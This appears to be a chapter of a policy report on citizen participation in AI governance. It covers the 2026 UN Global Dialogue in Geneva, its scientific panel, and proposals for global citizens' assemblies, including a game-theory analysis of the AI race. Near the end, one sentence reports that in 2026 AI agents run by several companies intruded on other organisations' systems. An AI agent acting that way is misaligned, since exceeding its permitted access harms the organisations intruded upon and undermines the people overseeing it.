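An open call takes little money or effort from the government because respondents do most of the work. Officials have to write a document, put a form online and read the replies, but they don't have to recruit a sample or pay participants, as the organisers of a citizens' assembly do. Respondents have to find the call, understand the subject and write an answer.

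Responding is much easier for an organisation that follows policy for a living. Suppose a proposed rule would cost one AI company 20 million euros and be worth five euros to each of ten million people. The public would gain 50 million euros in total, but no individual has a good financial reason to spend a weekend writing a submission for the sake of five euros. The company has an obvious financial reason to pay a lawyer for a month to oppose the rule. If officials judged public opinion by the replies, they would conclude that hardly anyone wanted the rule.

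Campaign groups and trade unions can partly correct the imbalance in who replies by speaking for many people, but they need money and staff too. Technical questions, short deadlines and obscure announcements make it harder to reply, especially for people who don't already have a representative in the capital. Short deadlines save the government a few weeks, but the replies it loses are mainly from the people it knows least about.

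More replies would not necessarily help, because a thousand self-selected replies can be as lopsided as a hundred. Individuals made up 74% of respondents to the American consultation, but that figure does not show what the 99.9999% of the population who did not reply thought.

Open calls are much better at collecting information than at measuring opinion. CDT's analysis of the gaps in EU law, for instance, was useful to the drafters whether or not most Europeans agreed with it, and a random sample of 150 people might not have included anyone who could write it. A government that wants expert corrections to a draft can reasonably use an open call, provided it doesn't present the responses as representative of public opinion.

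Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising calls for comment through trusted public figures, providing simpler explanations and holding regular online town halls. These measures would make taking part easier, but people would still have to give up their time and would need some reason to think it worthwhile. Across OECD countries, only 32% of people think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

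## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

A national call for comment reaches, at most, the people one government answers to. On 6 and 7 July 2026, the United Nations (UN) brought governments from most of the world to Geneva for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they discussed AI with companies, campaign groups and universities. States are the main stakeholders in the Dialogue. All 193 UN members can take part, but the Dialogue cannot require any of them to act.

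### A mandate to talk

World leaders promised the Dialogue in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. The General Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, set it up in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) reports that the Dialogue's main task is to hold open and inclusive discussions at annual meetings of up to two days. Participants may discuss topics such as how to make AI systems safe, but no state has to act on the discussions.

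The president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors as co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, see this choice as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums.

For six months before the meeting, the co-chairs gathered views in writing, online and in person. They received more than 1,500 written submissions, more than half of them from Asia and Africa. Civil society groups sent more than any other kind of respondent. The co-chairs also asked how to organise the Dialogue and what it could add to existing forums, questions that most governments leave out of a call for comment.

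IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire their own computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. An agenda based on governments' priorities may therefore differ from one based on organisations' priorities. Neither ranking shows what the world's people would put first, because respondents chose whether to take part.

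The resolution lists seven subjects, which became four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the divides between countries in access to AI and in the ability to use it
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, including transparency and human oversight

At the start of the session on the first theme, a UN Environment Programme official pointed out that its title named six dimensions of AI, including social and economic ones, but not the environment (transcript in United Nations, *AI opportunities and implications*). She asked for the environment to be on the next agenda. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Dialogue concerned only civilian AI, although in his speech he also called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

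### Evidence without recommendations

The General Assembly also created a scientific panel to inform the Dialogue. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and serve independently of their governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel.

The panel presented its first report on the opening morning. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel avoided policy recommendations because they would have politicised its evidence. Ressa told delegates that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and contained only what all 40 members could accept.

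This division of labour avoids a problem with the 2021 Global Assembly, whose expert committee narrowed the discussion by choosing a five-year horizon. But it works only if the delegates then discuss the evidence. The timetable had no slot for questions to the panel, and government speeches came next.

### Who came, and how far the United States stayed away

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at just over 3,000. Governments of 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations took part. Other sources give higher figures, such as the more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries reported in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A UN official said at the opening that more than 4,000 people had registered, so the higher figures may include people who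 registered but did not attend.

Aneja and Gupta write that the United States was absent, though they also say it may have been at the edge of the Dialogue rather than outside it. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, did speak, which Tanner and colleagues describe as participation at working level. Estonia, Georgia and Libya, by contrast, sent their heads of state. Richardson (2026), using notes taken at the meeting, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Strickland argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, and that governments should treat industry as a full partner.

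Sending an adviser rather than a more senior official was consistent with American policy. In February, the head of the American delegation to an AI summit in India had rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) traces the same position to the administration's AI plan of July 2025, which opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI. In Geneva, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to test them. The United States, which has more influence than any other government over the companies that build those systems, had already rejected the idea.

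Ordinary citizens had even less access. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, and non-governmental participants needed accreditation. Richardson reports that African representatives also complained of high visa refusal rates for their experts and proposed "AI passports" to get them into such meetings.

### Seventy-seven seconds for each country

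Governments were scheduled to have two plenary sessions, one of two hours and one of an hour and a half. Most speakers had three minutes, while heads of state and government and speakers for groups of countries had five. The organisers warned that microphones would switch off automatically. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* is the transcript of the opening.

At three minutes each, 163 delegations would need more than eight hours to speak. The three and a half hours available were enough for only 70, and for fewer when presidents took five minutes. The table shows how much time everyone would have had if it had been divided equally.

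| Sessions | Planned time | Possible speakers | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government plenaries | 3 hours 30 minutes | 163 delegations | 77 seconds |
| First stakeholder plenary | 1 hour | 1,000 organisations | under 4 seconds |
| All sessions after the panel's presentation | 17 hours 30 minutes | all of these | 54 seconds |

The last row is a generous estimate, because it adds up sessions that ran at the same time in different rooms and leaves no time for chairs, panels or changes of speaker. In practice, organisers divided the time unequally, so some people spoke properly and most listened. If 3,000 people attended for both days, they spent about 6,000 person-days, nearly twice as many as the French climate convention.

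A speaker can state a position in three minutes but not explain it. Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, had five minutes and announced five principles for AI in Africa. In the transcript, he had numbered only three when the chair thanked him and called the next speaker.

The speaking time is also too short for delegates to answer one another. Bengio told the delegates that the current path of AI development was "seriously dangerous". Soon afterwards, the vice-president of El Salvador said that the challenge was not to slow technological progress. These views may be compatible, since one can make a technology safer without slowing it much, but neither man had a chance under this format to find out what the other meant. Delegates spoke from a list fixed in advance, and the sessions on the four themes also began with speeches and a panel, followed by remarks from people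 who had signed up.

Splitting the delegations into small groups would help far more than adding days. There are 13,203 possible pairs among 163 delegations, and giving each pair one minute to talk while the rest listened would take 220 hours. In 17 rooms of nine or ten, each delegation could speak for at least 12 minutes in two hours and hear replies, much as the participants in Taiwan's 2024 assembly did. However, presidents might not travel to Geneva to address nine people, and a diplomat who hears a good argument, unlike a citizen in an assembly, usually needs permission from home before conceding anything.

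### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging. The first is that AI can do much good if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills determine which countries benefit. The third is that everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

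A government would find it hard to break any of these, because they contain no figure, deadline or named party. Participants in the Recursive Public project also agreed readily on general questions about governing AI and split when the questions became specific. The summary sets out the co-chairs' observations, so producing it did not require states to make concessions to one another.

Countries may agree less than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the scholars found no reference to them in Japan's or Türkiye's statements either. Omitting a subject from a short statement does not mean opposing it, but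 the scholars conclude that a human rights approach divides countries, and that universal access to AI is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. That result would be closer to what governments had asked for in the consultations than to the other respondents' concern with safety.

### Welcome, but to what end?

Civil society groups criticized the Dialogue less than they had the EU's drafting of its Code of Practice. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* commends the co-chairs for their "careful stewardship" and calls the first session a welcome beginning, but recommends changes for the second. Aneja and Gupta praise the range of people consulted. In their view, the Dialogue brought grassroots groups' long-standing concerns about the power of a few companies into a high-level meeting of governments.

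Aneja and Gupta object that speakers deplored the concentration of power and the harm done by AI systems but seldom said which company or government was responsible. They also question the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself. They see this assumption in the order of the themes, which puts opportunities and access ahead of safety and rights. They want the UN to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and to set mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines based on the documented harms.

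The UN could make that separation without anyone's permission, but only states can give the Dialogue powers of enforcement. The resolution passed by consensus probably partly because it required so little of them. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues more generally that the inclusiveness that makes a universal process legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder.

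Smaller groups of countries did sign documents that summer. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. But experts convened by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the Chinese project was more about optics than clear commitments, and questioned what the American-led partnership behind the June summit had to offer its members. Excluding most of the world therefore makes it easier to get signatures, though not necessarily on anything demanding. Several of the same experts saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape AI governance.

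### States, organisations and citizens

Treating states equally means representing their people unequally. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 inhabitants, is entitled to the same three minutes of speaking time as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Dahl foresaw this when he wrote that protecting small countries makes votes unequal. A delegate also speaks for a government, which may not have won an honest election and, even if it did, won it on issues other than AI.

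Organisations fill some of the gaps. A union can speak for workers whose government ignores them, and a disability group can raise problems that few ministers have considered. But they speak for their members or their cause, and the translator in Nairobi may have no organisation that knows her situation. Aneja and Gupta add that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room doesn't remove the differences in power between them.

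One proposal would give citizens a route into these meetings without turning them into delegates. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British non-profit, wrote it with three colleagues, one of them Rich Wilson of the Global Assemblies. They also sent a submission to the Dialogue's written consultation. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, sets out a system with three parts:

- In community assemblies, local people learn about AI and deliberate on it, using shared evidence. They can take decisions for their own area as well as send views upwards.
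- Transnational deliberation connects people across borders, for instance through assemblies whose members come from a world lottery.
- At "docking points", the leaders of international forums make room to hear, consider and engage with what these deliberations found.

Only the docking points are new, since the 2021 Global Assembly already had community meetings and a central assembly. Under the Citizens' Track, the translator might tell a community assembly how AI tools had changed her work. A transnational assembly could then compare her group's conclusions with those of groups elsewhere and present the result to the Dialogue's co-chairs. Each step would shorten what she said, and somebody would have to check that her point had not been lost.

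Davies writes that participation builds legitimacy and "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". Ireland's assembly on abortion, which was followed by a referendum, supports something like the second claim within one country. The evidence at global scale is against it so far, since negotiators in Glasgow seldom mentioned the Global Assembly's declaration.

Much would depend on where citizens' deliberation connected to the official process. A 20-minute presentation in the government plenary would displace almost seven national statements, and delegates would hear it after their governments had approved their speeches. Citizens could have more influence in the months before, while the co-chairs were still choosing themes. They would also need a reply. A duty to "engage" with a recommendation is looser than the one Taiwan's government accepted over Uber. The co-chairs could at least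 answer each recommendation in their summary without binding any state.

Someone would have to decide which deliberations the Dialogue should consider. If any group could connect its deliberation to the Dialogue, a company could submit results from a forum whose questions it wrote, and a government could submit results from an assembly whose members it picked. If the UN set standards for recruitment and evidence, small community groups might fail to meet them. Aneja and Gupta instead propose regular regional meetings with the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's priorities. These would be closer to where people use AI, but they can be as full of officials and professional campaigners as a global meeting.

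### A commission of presidents and chief executives

Four days before the Dialogue opened, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunication agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, a very different body with about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues describe it as pairing heads of state and government with company executives and the heads of UN agencies. Its industry members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

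The commission first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, and prioritised the digital divide affecting the 2.2 billion people still offline. If its members shared the three and a half hours that the Dialogue gave to governments, each could speak for almost five minutes. Some members could also carry out decisions themselves, since a chief executive can order a product change or pay for a data centre without consulting 163 governments.

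This may be an efficient arrangement for a task such as connecting schools to the internet, but it is much less suitable for deciding what the same companies may do, because the executives would be discussing limits on their own businesses. The commission's work is mainly about people who are offline, yet the membership Tanner and colleagues describe includes no seats for them. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 practitioners, officials and campaigners also met in Geneva on the same day to discuss, among other things, how to get human rights priorities into global governance after the Dialogue. Smith, by contrast, addressed the Dialogue and had a seat on the commission.

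### New York and Geneva in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The scientific panel will deliver another report beforehand. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the Dialogue's co-chairs.

The new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation expects them to work towards common understandings on priority areas, and thinks the months between the sessions will decide whether they succeed. In its first report, the scientific panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which would mean one or two doublings between the Geneva and New York sessions. The New York session is also the last under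 the Dialogue's present mandate, while the panel has a three-year term.

The UN has not announced a citizens' track for New York. It describes the Dialogue as a meeting of governments with the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community, the same categories as in 2026. The co-chairs could still use their consultations to create a way for a citizens' assembly to contribute, but an assembly that wanted to report by May would have to start recruiting almost at once.

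Davies sees another opportunity in the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The summit belongs to a separate series, held so far in Britain, South Korea, France and India, so the host government has some freedom over the programme. At an event during the Dialogue, the Swiss official Jorge Cancio asked people to keep expectations realistic and aim for tangible results in small steps. An official Swiss reply to the 20 proposals from EPFL's citizens' assembly would be one such step.

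## Proposals for a worldwide deliberation on AI

The Citizens' Track would carry citizens' conclusions into meetings that governments already hold. Other proposals would have the world's people deliberate on AI in their own right. They differ on how much time there is and who should call people together. Some advocates of citizens' assemblies would rather spend the money locally.

### Five options from 2024

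In mid-2024, Connected by Data and Iswe, which Rich Wilson heads, used interviews and workshops to explore how citizens of many countries could deliberate on AI. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies presents the outcome as a series of options instead of a single design. Davies (2024) counts five proposals in *OpenGovHub discussion*.

The options are a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, a series of dialogues in many places, an online process that pools the views of large numbers of people, and adding AI as a topic to deliberations on other subjects. The table illustrates one way to set up each option, but the paper does not specify these arrangements.

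| Option | Convener | Participants | Output | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and reports | The summit's host government | People from a worldwide lottery | Comments on draft conclusions | Governments at the summit |
| Independent global assembly | Foundations and civil society groups | People from a worldwide lottery | Recommendations | The UN, states and companies |
| Dialogues in many places | Local organisations with shared materials | Residents of each place | Reports that others can compare | Local authorities, then an international forum |
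| Online process | A research group or an AI company | Thousands of people | Statements with measured support | Those who write the rules for models |
| AI within other deliberations | The organisers of, say, a health assembly | That assembly's members | A set of proposals on AI | Whoever commissioned the assembly |

Who convenes a deliberation affects both how free the participants are and whether anyone listens to them. A government that hosts a summit can put a citizens' review on the programme, but it can also keep the review from examining its own companies. Foundations can leave the question open, as the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly did, but negotiators may not have promised to consider the answer. Adding AI to the agenda of an assembly on another subject is the cheapest option, since somebody has already recruited and paid the members, but they might have only an afternoon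 to discuss it.

*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) lists the four next steps that the options paper recommended: connecting deliberation to institutions, investing in large-scale deliberation, building a way to learn from it, and working with social movements. Reema Patel, who directs the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Wilson write that the permanent assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, had adopted all four.

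Deliberation on AI was due to start in early 2026, but the assembly that met that winter discussed food and climate instead. Climate had been the starting point all along, and its backers included a host of the UN climate conference, whereas AI had no comparable sponsor.

Another group tried to secure several audiences in advance for its planned dialogue. According to *A Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance*, the dialogue would feed into the Global Digital Compact, the UN telecommunication agency's AI for Good initiative and the principles of a UN advisory body. Having several audiences gives the organisers more than one chance of being heard, but each audience can leave it to the others to respond.

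### A plan for a short timetable

Hélène Landemore's August 2026 plan starts from the possibility that there is no time for a proper assembly. A month earlier, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, had called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act immediately. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objects that their statement mentions society only as a beneficiary.

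*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) pointed to a worldwide tradition of public meetings, from Swiss cantons to Indian villages and East African barazas. Given a few years, Landemore would still prefer to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly, ideally combined with local referendums. Her new plan instead starts with the fastest method she can find and adds the slower ones as time allows.

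The deliberation would start with a consultation through chatbots. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies would use their AI models to ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a short draft of principles that much of the world could accept. Michiel Bakker, one of the designers of the Habermas Machine, had suggested such a global constitution for AI in March. Landemore thinks breaking down the results by region might show more concern for individual privacy in the West and more interest in development and control over data in Africa and India.

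Next, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. They would test it, correct the models' reasons for it and replace recommendations they found inadequate. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, compares this stage to Engaged California, a state platform where residents are deliberating on AI's effects on work and society. Gardels edits the magazine that published Landemore's plan, so his support is not an independent review, but his example shows that a public authority, not only a company, can run this stage.

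Finally, countries and regions would hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly would receive their results and could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Governments would have to supply money, official standing and a commitment to act. Landemore sees the UN as the natural body to convene the global assembly and to ensure that companies do not end up owning a process they started.

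The draft is meant to come first so that humanity has at least that much if powerful AI arrives within a year. If it takes ten years, slower deliberation will have replaced the draft long before then.

### What a fast draft would settle

Landemore expects the slower stages to take over before the draft "hardens into something unexamined". However, a draft can quickly become difficult to change. Colombia's AI roadmap kept the structure of its draft, and the discussion groups in Landemore's second stage would also start from headings that other people wrote. An AI company could also train a model on the draft within weeks, which would give the company a commercial reason to resist changes to the draft.

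The draft matters most if time runs out, which is the situation she designed it for. Nobody would then get to correct it, and the only text would come from the least deliberative stage. Organisers could reduce the problem by giving the draft an expiry date and letting the discussion groups answer the original questions before they read it. These precautions would take little time, but they would not help if the later groups never met.

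#### An unrepresentative beginning

For the three companies she names, Landemore reports about a billion monthly users each for ChatGPT and Meta AI, and more than 900 million for Gemini. If nobody used more than one of these assistants, they would reach 2.9 billion people, a little over a third of humanity. But many people use more than one, most people in China use other assistants, and only some users would answer. If one in a hundred did, the organisers would have tens of millions of replies but still wouldn't know what the other users thought.

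Landemore concedes that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a fair answer to someone who would rather have no consultation until it can include everybody. It is a weaker defence of an emergency plan, because the correction may come too late. American women waited 133 years after the drafting of the federal constitution for a guaranteed right to vote, while Landemore's plan is a response to the possibility that there are less than two years to act.

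Company staff already choose the rules for assistants that a billion people use, so even a lopsided consultation could improve on the present by adding views that those staff lack. But it would do harm if a company presented the result as humanity's consent. Frazier interviewed Landemore in October for the podcast *Scaling Laws*, and they ended by discussing representation, expertise and the power of the platforms. Platform power is the hardest of these problems to solve within the first stage, because the same firm would hold the conversations, own the model that summarised them and have an interest in the conclusions.

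Landemore proposes that several models debate the draft, so that outsiders can see which positions the models took and abandoned. She acknowledges that a few companies would still control all the models, and that models tend to represent the world's moral views as less diverse than they are. Independent researchers with access to the anonymised raw answers would be a better check than another model from the same companies.

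#### Principles that no court enforces

A constitution produced in this way would not be legally binding. Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments invoke, campaigners cite and states damage their reputations by ignoring. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. But she argues that a coalition that wants to restrain AI companies needs an agreed text to unite around.

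The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had advantages that a chatbot consultation would lack. States adopted it through the UN General Assembly in 1948 and later turned much of its content into two treaties, which came into force in 1976. Landemore herself writes that its weight grew over decades, but a text meant to influence AI within months would not have that long.

Landemore also suggests quicker penalties. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. This could be effective against a state that needs to import chips, but it is hard to see who would impose it on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and own most of the computing power. Frazier's council of 100 Americans would cover far fewer people than Landemore's constitution, but it would have a much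 firmer hold on developers because a single government would back it through federal contracts.

People also have to keep demanding the principles after the assembly ends. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research that concentrates on sortition and short-lived "mini-publics", an approach it associates with Landemore. It proposes to study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a political party can raise the same broken promise every year, which will probably be difficult for a hundred people from 60 countries who met online for three months.

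### The race as a stag hunt

In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a more specific job for a world assembly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as the company's employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Yet *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because the race among American companies is tied to the race between the United States and China. The main argument against binding rules at home is the fear that China would win, so ending the race between countries would remove the companies' best excuse.

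Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will leave first.

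The stag represents a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country gains by continuing to race alone. The payoffs below are invented, but their order is the one the argument requires. In each cell, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China.

| | China paces itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
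| United States paces itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China paces itself, the United States gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Both outcomes in which the countries do the same thing are therefore stable, and what each country does depends on what it expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will pace itself. Pacing is the better choice for the United States when

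4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

Landemore and Tang look for assurance instead of coercion because a government that would rather not race to develop AI may slow down once it is confident enough that its rival will too. For example, it might race if it is 60% sure of this, but slow down if an inspector raises its confidence to 70%, without any threat or world government.

Assurance gets harder with more players. Suppose there are six companies and a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail. A company that considers each of its five rivals 90% reliable, independently of the others, should put the chance that all five hold back at only 59%, so with the same payoffs it would race.

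#### Where the argument fails

Now suppose that a country that races while the other holds back gets 5 instead of 3. The United States would then get 5 rather than 4 by racing if China held back, and 2 rather than 0 by racing if China raced. Racing is better either way, and the same holds for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and perfect assurance no longer helps, because a country that knew for certain its rival was holding back would still do better by racing.

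Whether the right number is 3 or 5 depends largely on how dangerous people think the race is. Suppose a lead is worth 5 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if the leader loses control of its own system. With a 40% chance of disaster, racing ahead is worth 3 on average, as in the table. With a 10% chance, it is worth 4.5, which is more than a shared slowdown. The two options are worth the same at 20%. Two governments can therefore see the same race as different games. If only one of them sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race and the other will have to follow.

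The public statements fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The companies' quick agreement on evaluators looks like hunters checking on each other, and Landemore and Tang also cite more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who asked Washington to back an international slowdown. But President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would put it. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece by the campaign group Eumans, reports that Trump also dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and believing that the danger is low would lead him to the same position.

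According to Eunews, even Amodei proposes that companies in democracies slow down only as far as America's lead over China permits. That limit is compatible with a stag hunt, since a player who doubts that the others will cooperate will keep a safer option available. It also shows why conduct alone can't reveal which game the governments are playing. Mistrustful players race in both games, so an observer would have to know what each government would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

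Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate if they play repeatedly and see each other's moves, because each can threaten to go back to racing for good. With the payoffs above, holding back is then the better choice as long as a player values each next round at least a third as much as the present one. Verification would be useful again, because neither side can respond to a breach it hasn't noticed. But a government that believes the winner takes everything does not expect a next round. Sanctions could also help. A penalty of more than 1 for racing against a rival that holds back would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, though somebody would have to be strong enough to impose it.

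### An assembly as witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness whom all parties find credible. The evaluators could provide verification, since they would see inside the companies' systems and could report whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which will not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government.

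Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, because it could represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. A company's rivals would have little reason to suspect that a fisherman in Indonesia or a teacher in Peru wants that company to win. Members could question the evaluators in public and say how much risk people are willing to take, which is not a technical question.

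A randomly selected lay assembly could not find a hidden data centre. It would know only what inspectors showed it, so its judgment about compliance could be no more reliable than the inspection. For nuclear material, states rely on professional inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An assembly would be much more useful in setting the thresholds and judging whether an explanation for a breach was acceptable than in certifying that no breach had occurred.

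An assembly acting as a witness might also not seem neutral to both Washington and Beijing. In the 2021 draw, 18 of the 100 points fell in China, and a member living under an authoritarian government could hardly accuse that government of cheating. Beijing would have grounds to call the assembly Western if organisers left such countries out, but letting governments approve the members would give Washington grounds to ignore it.

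An assembly could still affect the race by changing what governments want. Hendrix counts five national polls in 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls were worded differently, and the results don't show what people would give up for a slower pace. A president would find it harder to dismiss an assembly that still wanted to slow down after hearing about rivalry with China and delayed medical treatments. In terms of the table, racing would become less attractive politically. But this depends on voters being able to punish their leaders, so the pressure would differ between the United States and China.

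### The case for starting locally

Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the research centre GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, would not begin with a world assembly. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they object to the level at which others want to use citizens' assemblies, but not to the method itself. Chwalisz helped design the first permanent citizens' assemblies in Paris, Brussels and the German-speaking part of Belgium.

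Verhulst and Chwalisz argue that deliberation changes something only if an authority can carry out the result, and that no global public authority has "teeth". Global bodies publish principles they cannot enforce. An assembly attached to them has the same weakness and also tends to produce general principles. Verhulst and Chwalisz point to the 2021 Global Assembly, whose declaration consists of seven one-sentence statements. They can find hardly any concrete effect of the process beyond a worthwhile experience for its members.

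Much of AI's good and harm is also local. Whether a hospital should let software decide who sees a doctor first is partly a question of values, and people in two countries may reasonably answer it differently. Local residents know things about the hospital that a global panel would never hear. They can attend a meeting, see what the managers do afterwards and complain if nothing happens. Verhulst and Chwalisz think this closeness builds trust and can earn AI systems a "social license", the informal consent of the community they affect.

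Local decisions can then spread. If one city writes good rules for buying AI, other cities can copy them, and suppliers that want to sell to many of these cities have to adapt their products. Verhulst and Chwalisz cite a GovLab database with 153 examples of local AI governance. They would use money intended for a single global assembly to support assemblies in cities, regions and universities, citizen deliberation on EU policy, training in AI for local people, and data rules that respect local norms but remain compatible with global standards.

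On this view, a global assembly gives people a little influence over the largest decisions. A nurse whose hospital is about to buy an AI system would clearly be better served by a local assembly, which gives people real control over smaller decisions.

The examples in this field only partly support the argument. Being local does not guarantee that an assembly gets a response, since no authority had committed to respond to the one in French-speaking Switzerland. A global assembly can also be specific, as the 2026 assembly's call on farm subsidies was more exact than much of what the European panel produced. A database of 153 initiatives shows that local governments are active, but it does not show whether their rules work.

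The main argument on the other side, from Patel and Wilson, is that a handful of companies and states hold the power to shape AI and operate globally, while national regulation mostly reacts to harms after they occur. A city council in Nairobi can refuse to buy an AI system but can't stop criminals elsewhere from using it to attack the city's hospitals. Good local rules, however many there are, also can't determine whether the developer trains a more capable system.

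Verhulst and Chwalisz say that they do not reject globalism, and their long-term aim is a model with local and global layers. Landemore's plan and the Citizens' Track on AI also have both. The remaining dispute is mostly about which layer to fund first, and the answer depends on the issue. Deliberation about rules for schools and hospitals can start locally now, but deliberation about the pace of frontier AI can start locally only in the few places where developers and their governments are based.

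### The danger of deliberating too early

A worldwide assembly might also meet too early, even if it chose its members well. If one on the environment had met in the early 1970s, its members might well have put air pollution first and left climate change for later, which would have been sensible given what most people then knew. For years afterwards, a government could have told anyone who raised climate change that the world's citizens had already set their priorities.

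AI changes much faster than the climate. Meta's forums moved from discussing chatbots to discussing agents within a year. In 2026, as Hendrix notes, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. A global constitution written in 2023 would probably have covered polite and truthful answers in detail but barely addressed such intrusions. Experts who brief an assembly can mention dangers that have not yet appeared, but members have to weigh these against harms they know from their own lives, and organisers who consider such dangers far-fetched may not invite those experts.

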